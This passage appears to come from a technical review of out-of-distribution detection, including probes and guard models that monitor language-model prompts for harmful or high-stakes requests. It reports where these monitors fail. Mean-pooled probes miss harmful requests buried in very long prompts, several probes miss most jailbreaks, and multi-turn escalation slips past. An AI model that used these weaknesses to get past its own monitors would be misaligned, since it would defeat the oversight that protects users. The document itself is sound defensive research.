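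McKenzie and colleagues had better results on new data. They used a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's response could have serious consequences. These conversations don't have to be harmful or unfamiliar, but the probe faces the same problem of applying what it learned to new kinds of text.

They trained the probes only on prompts generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and varied the prompts' tone, length, language and style. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily. They then tested the probes on 6,461 examples from six outside collections, including medical notes, conversations about mental health, and requests to use software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 91%, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

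The variety of the training prompts may explain why these probes transferred better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose harmful examples came from one set. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people largely agreed with the labels.

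At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model acting as a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples, half of them high-stakes, from the collection where the probe would be used improved its AUROC noticeably. The synthetic prompts remained useful even with 256 such examples.

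### One request among 900,000 tokens

A change in input length is another kind of shift, and how well a probe works after it depends largely on pooling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google DeepMind has deployed on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the designs were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. For the long tests, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

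| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

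An invented example shows why the mean fails. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and every other token scores −1. The mean is 2 in a 200-token prompt, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

Attention still dilutes the request's contribution once the prompt is long enough. If the probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 2% in the long one. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a long prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If ordinary token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 2.7 among 200 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000.

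Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest window score. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful request still stands out however much code surrounds it.

A detector's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and measured a weighted average of its errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most. The typical run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Choosing the best of 100 runs by validation error typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

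The jailbreak results are harder to explain. Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by applying known tricks to the short attacks, and none of the probes trained on them. The mean-pooled linear probe missed five times as many jailbreaks as original short attacks, while the attention probe missed fewer. The added text may dilute the mean, and attention may pick out suspicious phrases in it, but the attention probe also contains a small perceptron that the linear one lacks, which could explain some of the difference. We can also infer little from a fixed list of known tricks about how the probes would handle an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it gets through.

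Conversations that become harmful over several turns were hard to detect, even when the training data included similar examples. The selected probe missed 26% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 14% but flagged more of the harmless conversations about security than the probe did.

### False alarms on harmless prompts

Distance scores and trained classifiers make different mistakes on harmless text. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations. They then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score. This distance was measured from safe training conversations in the guard's final layer. They set thresholds to flag 1%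 of familiar safe conversations and tested on seven types of unseen failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and insecure code.

| Monitor | Unseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

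Perplexity is higher when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the text a lower probability. The Swahili conversations were machine translations of harmless ones. The distance flagged almost all of them, so the guard's final layer clearly encoded the change of language, but the guard's safe-or-unsafe output did not reflect it. The guard caught 90.8% of the familiar kind of failure, but the same selectivity made it miss most unseen failures. The guard is a whole fine-tuned model, so these figures don't show how a small probe would classify the same Swahili text.

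Twenty harmless examples removed most of the false alarms, because a few distant points can greatly increase the variance in one direction. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance to about 6. Since the squared distance is divided by the variance, it falls from 10,000 to about 1,700. The share of unseen failures caught stayed the same. However, someone has to notice each new kind of harmless text and add examples of it. Using the distance raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46.3% to 64.7%, but the share of insecure code caught rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

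Alarming words can mislead trained probes. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a message about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

Training on such prompts helps, but the benefit doesn't fully transfer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. The probes' AUROC was 88% to 93% on XSTest but only 67% to 84% on OR-Bench, a similar collection by other writers. They flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt had an AUROC of 73% on XSTest and 64% on OR-Bench,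 so for one of the four language models, the probe was only 3 points better on OR-Bench.

A trained probe may also miss harmful prompts in a new language. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tests English-trained probes on other languages and finds that, when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, the probes do worse in languages with less available text. Training on more languages may not solve this. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrains a harm probe on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each, and compares it with an English-only version on the same test. The ten-language probe's AUROC was 0.6 points lower on average across four language models; it was 3.3 points higher on one model and lower on the other three.

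A distance score doesn't have to flag everything unfamiliar if it also uses harmful examples. Fomin tested a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average harmful prompt with its distance to the average harmless one. The detector flags a prompt far from both only if it is closer to the harmful average. These are the results on datasets held out of training, with Llama-3.1-8B.

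| Held-out dataset | Logistic regression | Two distances |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail (attacks in emails), caught | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| HarmBench, caught | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password), caught | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Enron (ordinary work emails), flagged | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| 10k Prompts (varied ordinary requests), flagged | 7.6% | 4.5% |

The regression was more accurate on average, at 81.8% compared with 76.0%, but it raised more false alarms on all five harmless datasets. Fomin did not match the two methods' false-alarm rates in this comparison, so some of the regression's higher catch rate may come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts.

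The difference almost disappears if the language model's representations are trained for the task. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) first fine-tunes the representations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. A trained classifier was then only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than classifying prompts by their distance to typical examples on two benchmarks, and 1.8 points more accurate on a third. Fine-tuning had already done most of the separation that a probe's weights have to do on a frozen network.

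## How can a few examples be used without missing other shifts?

A score based on distance from the ID data responds to shifts in any direction, but only weakly. A detector trained on a few OOD examples responds strongly to similar shifts, but it can miss other shifts or even score the shifted inputs as less OOD than ID inputs. Adding the two scores keeps part of each one's strength, as long as the trained detector's score gets little weight when there are few examples.

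An invented case shows the trade-off. Suppose a network supplies 100 independent feature statistics, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID inputs. The distance score adds up their squares. The learned score measures how far an input lies along the direction of the training shift. The combined score scales both to the same spread on ID inputs and adds them. These are the resulting AUROCs:

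| New shift | Distance | Learned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as in training, length 3 | 67% | 98% | 95% |
| At right angles, length 3 | 67% | 50% | 62% |
| At right angles, length 20 | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Opposite direction, length 3 | 67% | 2% | 10% |

The sum loses three points on the familiar shift but recovers most of the distance's benefit on shifts at right angles to that one. It still fails on the opposite shift, because the learned score's error there is too large for the distance to offset. If the learned score could only raise the total, that 10% would rise to slightly above chance, and the result in the top row would fall by about a point.

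*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) tested a combination on real anomalies. It trained detectors on ten examples of one kind of anomaly and tested them only on other kinds. KDAD learns from normal images alone, DevNet learns a single score from normal images and anomalies, and the paper's own method, DRA, adds up several scores.

| AUROC on unseen kinds | KDAD | DevNet | DRA |
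|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 84.7% | 93.5% |
| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Fabric | 58.0% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Solar cells | 73.7% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Photographs from Mars | 64.4% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Endoscopy | 40.3% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

DevNet beat KDAD, a detector trained without example anomalies, on four of the six datasets, although it had seen none of the test anomalies in training. It did worse than KDAD on the other two, the solar cells and the Mars photographs. When DevNet was trained on one anomaly instead of ten, it did worse than KDAD on three datasets.

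DRA gives each source of evidence its own small classifier. One learns from the real anomalies. Another learns from artificial ones, which on the factory and Mars images are normal pictures with a recoloured rectangle pasted in the wrong place. A third uses the difference between an image's activations and the average over five normal images, much like NMD but without averaging over positions. The final score is the sum of these three classifiers' scores minus a fourth classifier's score for normality. DRA trains its whole network and KDAD uses a different network, so the table is only indirect evidence about small detectors on frozen features.

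### Starting with no outliers

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) propose a method that starts as a pure distance and takes in examples as it meets them, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, CSO, needs no labels after deployment. For each new batch of images, it goes through these steps:

1. Score every image collected so far with the current detector.
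2. Label an image OOD if its score passes a threshold that 95% of the training images stay below.
3. Fit a second detector to the images labelled OOD.
4. Combine the two detectors and use the result on the next batch.

The starting detector takes channel means at four depths of a frozen ResNet-18. At each depth it measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new image to its two nearest ID images, and it adds up the averages. Call this total σ_in. The second detector does the same calculation with the images labelled OOD, which gives σ_out. The few-shot score is

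score = σ_in − λ · σ_out

The factor λ depends on how well the data pin down each covariance matrix. CSO resamples each set of images many times, recomputes the matrix, and measures how much it varies. If U is this variability, then

λ = min(1, 3 × U(ID images) / U(OOD images))

With few OOD images, their matrix varies a lot and λ is small. With none, λ is zero and only the original distance remains.

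Invented distances show why a small λ also helps with new kinds of outlier.

| Input | σ_in | σ_out | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 10 | 2 | −1 | −8 |
| Known kind of outlier | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| New kind of outlier | 12 | 20 | 12 | 6 | −8 |

At λ = 1, the new outlier gets the same score as a normal input because it lies farther from the known outliers than the normal input does. At λ = 0.3, its score still clearly differs from a normal input's, and the known outlier is easier to separate from normal inputs than before.

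Doorenbos and colleagues tested very small numbers of correctly labelled examples on CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as OOD.

| OOD examples | Mahalanobis, λ fixed at 1 | Mahalanobis, λ scaled | Two nearest neighbours, λ scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 92.7% |

Compared with using no examples, five examples raised the detector's AUROC by about five points with scaling but made it slightly worse without scaling. Five examples can cover at most five of the nine OOD classes, so the detector must also have improved somewhat on the unseen classes, or at least not become worse at detecting them.

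CSO also trains an ordinary image classifier on its labels, and this classifier's share of the final score grows by 1/300 with every image labelled OOD. At 300 images, the score uses only the classifier, so the distance no longer helps detect new shifts. Designers who expect new shifts should probably cap the classifier's share.

The medical benchmark has three parts. In the chest X-rays, diseased lungs are OOD; in the finger X-rays, other body parts are; and in the retina photographs, severe diabetic eye disease is. The deployed detector sees 250 to 500 unlabelled images, of which 10% or 20% are OOD. These are AUROCs averaged over the whole deployment:

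| Method | Chest | Fingers | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, no OOD data | 85.3% | 90.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary two-class network | 74.0% | 84.3% | 80.3% |
| AdaODD, which adds test images to a memory | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| CSO | 90.9% | 91.8% | 83.1% |

CSO had the best average, but it beat the plain Mahalanobis distance by only one point on fingers, and AdaODD beat it on retinas. Wrong labels may explain the retina result. Each retina batch has about 45 normal images and five diseased ones. A threshold that flags 5% of normal images wrongly labels about two of them OOD. At that threshold, the plain Mahalanobis distance catches only 29% of the diseased images, or between one and two per batch. If CSO's starting detector is similar, most of its first "OOD" examples are healthy retinas. The same estimate for chest X-rays gives about five correct labels for every two wrong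 ones.

In all three parts, the later OOD images come from the same source as the earlier ones. The results therefore show that a detector can adapt to a source it has already encountered, but not that it still detects shifts from other sources.

### Two views of the normal data

Another way to avoid overfitting to known outliers is not to use any. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) describes GROOD, which combines two simple classifiers on frozen CLIP features. The first, a linear probe trained as a logistic regression over the ID classes, gives its highest raw class score. The second, a nearest-mean classifier, gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the closest class average.

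When ID and OOD images differed only in their classes, the probe did better, averaging 94.4% to the nearest mean's 85.1%. When the OOD images also came from a different collection, the nearest mean was slightly ahead, at 98.1% to 97.0%.

GROOD treats the two scores as a point on a plane. For each ID class it fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the training points. For OOD inputs it assumes a very broad bell curve centred on zero, since unfamiliar images should score low on both. It then computes

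r = (density under the ID curve) / (density under the assumed OOD curve)

and flags the input if r falls below a limit. The user chooses what share of ID inputs the system may reject, and GROOD sets a separate limit for each class to match. A single limit on the probe's raw score would reject some classes far more often than others, which matters if the classes are, for example, groups of patients.

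With CIFAR-10 as ID, GROOD reached 97.3% against CIFAR-100 and at least 99.7% on six other datasets. Its weak results come from distinctions that CLIP's features do not capture. When six of the ten house-number digits were ID and the other four were OOD, GROOD scored 76.1%, while a network trained on the digits scored 97.1%. On closely related aircraft models, the corresponding scores were 54.2% and 82.3%.

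This scheme could use a few known outliers and still keep its general assumption. Suppose the OOD density becomes an equal mixture of the broad curve and a narrow one around the known examples. The mixture is always at least half the broad curve, so r can at most double for any input. The evidence that a new kind of outlier is OOD therefore weakens only a little, whereas CSO's subtraction of a distance has no such limit. Vojíř and colleagues did not test this extension.

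### Updating from unlabelled inputs

Other methods also learn from unlabelled inputs during deployment. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a dictionary of the test inputs that look least like ID data. An input's score depends on its similarity to ID examples minus its similarity to the dictionary. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the dictionary raised the average AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector from 82.4% to 93.6% on far-OOD data, but only from 80.2% to 82.1% on near-OOD data.

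In another test, the detector received one OOD dataset after another. It scored 91.8% on Textures when that dataset came first and 86.3% when it came last, after scenes and house numbers, compared with 83.7% without the dictionary. Memories of earlier shifts made the dictionary less useful for a new one, but the detector still did better than it did without the dictionary.

The dictionary can fill with normal inputs. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) studied this problem in detectors that add a fixed share of every batch to the dictionary. OOD inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none, and the detector adds the most unusual normal inputs instead. It then starts to treat similar normal inputs as suspicious and adds them too.

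Let ρ be the share of dictionary entries that are really ID. In Balachandran's measurements, the share of wrong entries among new additions followed a straight line, a + bρ. The dictionary settles where this equals ρ:

ρ = a / (1 − b)

The slope b was about 0.95, which multiplies the basic error rate a by 20. An error rate of 2% therefore makes 40% of the dictionary wrong, and 5% fills it entirely with normal inputs. Over 96 combinations of network and data, with OOD inputs rare and in bursts, the dictionaries became more than 90% normal inputs and the average AUROC fell by 16.3 points. In a repeat with new random seeds, it fell by 11.4 points.

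This feedback may be weaker in the method of Yang and colleagues, who choose dictionary entries only by their similarity to ID data. But they too found that a very large dictionary collects ID inputs and detects OOD inputs less well.

Balachandran's remedy adds an input to the dictionary only if it looks extreme compared with a fixed reserve of in-distribution examples, which later additions can't alter. Wrong entries then never exceeded 11.1%. The remedy removes the harm, but on these features the safe dictionary did not improve detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.

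Wrong labels can also reverse a detector. DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tracks the average ID input and the average OOD input, and scores new inputs by which average is closer. If early labels are bad enough, the two averages swap places and later updates keep them swapped. DART therefore regularly compares them with the inputs the classifier is most confident about, and swaps them back if necessary. A single OOD average also works less well for a mixture of OOD inputs. When five OOD datasets arrived together, the AUROC fell to 68.1%.

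*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a small detector on frozen CLIP features, using CLIP's own confidence as the label. When the stream contained no OOD inputs, the detector began to reject normal images, so the method mixes in images of random noise as examples to reject. CLIP stays frozen because updating it on imperfectly filtered inputs can make it worse. When another method, Tent, updated parts of CLIP on inputs that had passed a filter, a combined measure of classification and detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.5% to 77.8%. With a perfect filter, it would have risen to 89.3%.

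Even with perfect labels, updating a detector doesn't always improve it. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) updated time-series detectors only on readings known to be normal. Detection clearly improved in 90 of 180 cases. The average change in the area under the precision–recall curve ranged from a gain of 45 points on one dataset to a loss of 9 on another.

### Asking a person about some of the inputs

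A detector that learns only from the inputs it flags can't discover the shifts it misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) addresses this by having a person label every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because only one in five is checked. *ASAT* uses the labels to retrain a two-layer network on frozen features and to set a threshold intended to accept at most 5% of OOD inputs.

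The threshold used for TNR95 does not limit the share of OOD inputs that get through. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this share can be 60% to 96%.

In tests where a fifth of the inputs were OOD, Yamada and colleagues kept misses below 5% as long as the OOD data stayed the same. Their retrained detector eventually accepted more ID inputs than a fixed score with an adjustable threshold. When the OOD inputs changed from scenes to CIFAR-100 images halfway through, the retrained detector at first missed more of the new outliers than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in the old ones. It recovered after collecting new labels, and did so faster if it used only recent labels.

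The number of labels needed depends on how rare OOD inputs are. The system begins by flagging everything and first retrains after 100 OOD examples. That takes about 500 labels if one input in five is OOD, and about 100,000 if one in 1,000 is.

### Why most alarms are false

Rarity also determines what an alarm means. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general,

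share of alarms that are real = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of inputs that are OOD, c the share of those caught, and f the false-alarm rate.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.09%, with the detection rate c still at 90%. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of in-distribution data, because only about one in 1,100 normal inputs would score above it. Adding a second check on flagged inputs may be easier. If that check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 24% of the remaining alarms are real.

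Combining detectors can raise the false-alarm rate. If a distance score and a learned detector each flag 5% of normal inputs and either can raise an alarm, the combined rate can reach 10%. To keep the total at 5%, each needs a stricter threshold, such as one that flags 2.5% of normal inputs. A new detector therefore has to catch enough extra OOD inputs to make up for those the others miss at their stricter thresholds.

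### When the normal data change

A threshold set on ID data fixes the false-alarm rate only for inputs that resemble those data, and p-value methods have the same limitation. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold lets 95% of them through. If a new camera makes the scores 30% more spread out, false alarms rise from 5% to about 10%. If it instead raises the average score by half a standard deviation, they rise to nearly 13%.

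Balachandran found a gap of this size between ordinary training and test data. The thresholds were set to flag 10% of normal training inputs, but they flagged 19.4% of normal test inputs. Correcting the average did not help, because the spread had changed.

Larger changes can also make the ranking worse. Lee, Yang and colleagues applied noise, blur and other corruptions to both ImageNet photographs and OOD images. The average AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector using several layers fell from 86.9% to 36.4%, which means it usually rated the corrupted ID images as more unusual than the corrupted OOD ones. DART, which uses no training data, scored 89.1% on the corrupted images, but half of each test batch was OOD, which made its two averages much easier to find.

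A simple remedy is to set the threshold on recent unlabelled inputs so that the detector flags the highest-scoring 5%. If a fraction p of those inputs is OOD, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%/(1 − p), which is 5.005% when one input in 1,000 is OOD. But if a burst makes 10% of recent inputs OOD, a detector that flags only 5% must miss at least half of the OOD inputs.

No method can avoid this problem entirely without labels or further assumptions. Balachandran proved that a harmless change in the normal data and an influx of outliers can produce the same stream of inputs. His method estimates how many recent inputs are OOD and adjusts the threshold cautiously. It kept false alarms below the 10% target in all 1,695 tests with changed data, but typically caught only about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with correct labels. Thresholds set on held-out normal data from the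 test period gave a false-alarm rate of 10.0%, so it is worth the effort to collect a fresh sample of inputs that a person has confirmed as normal.
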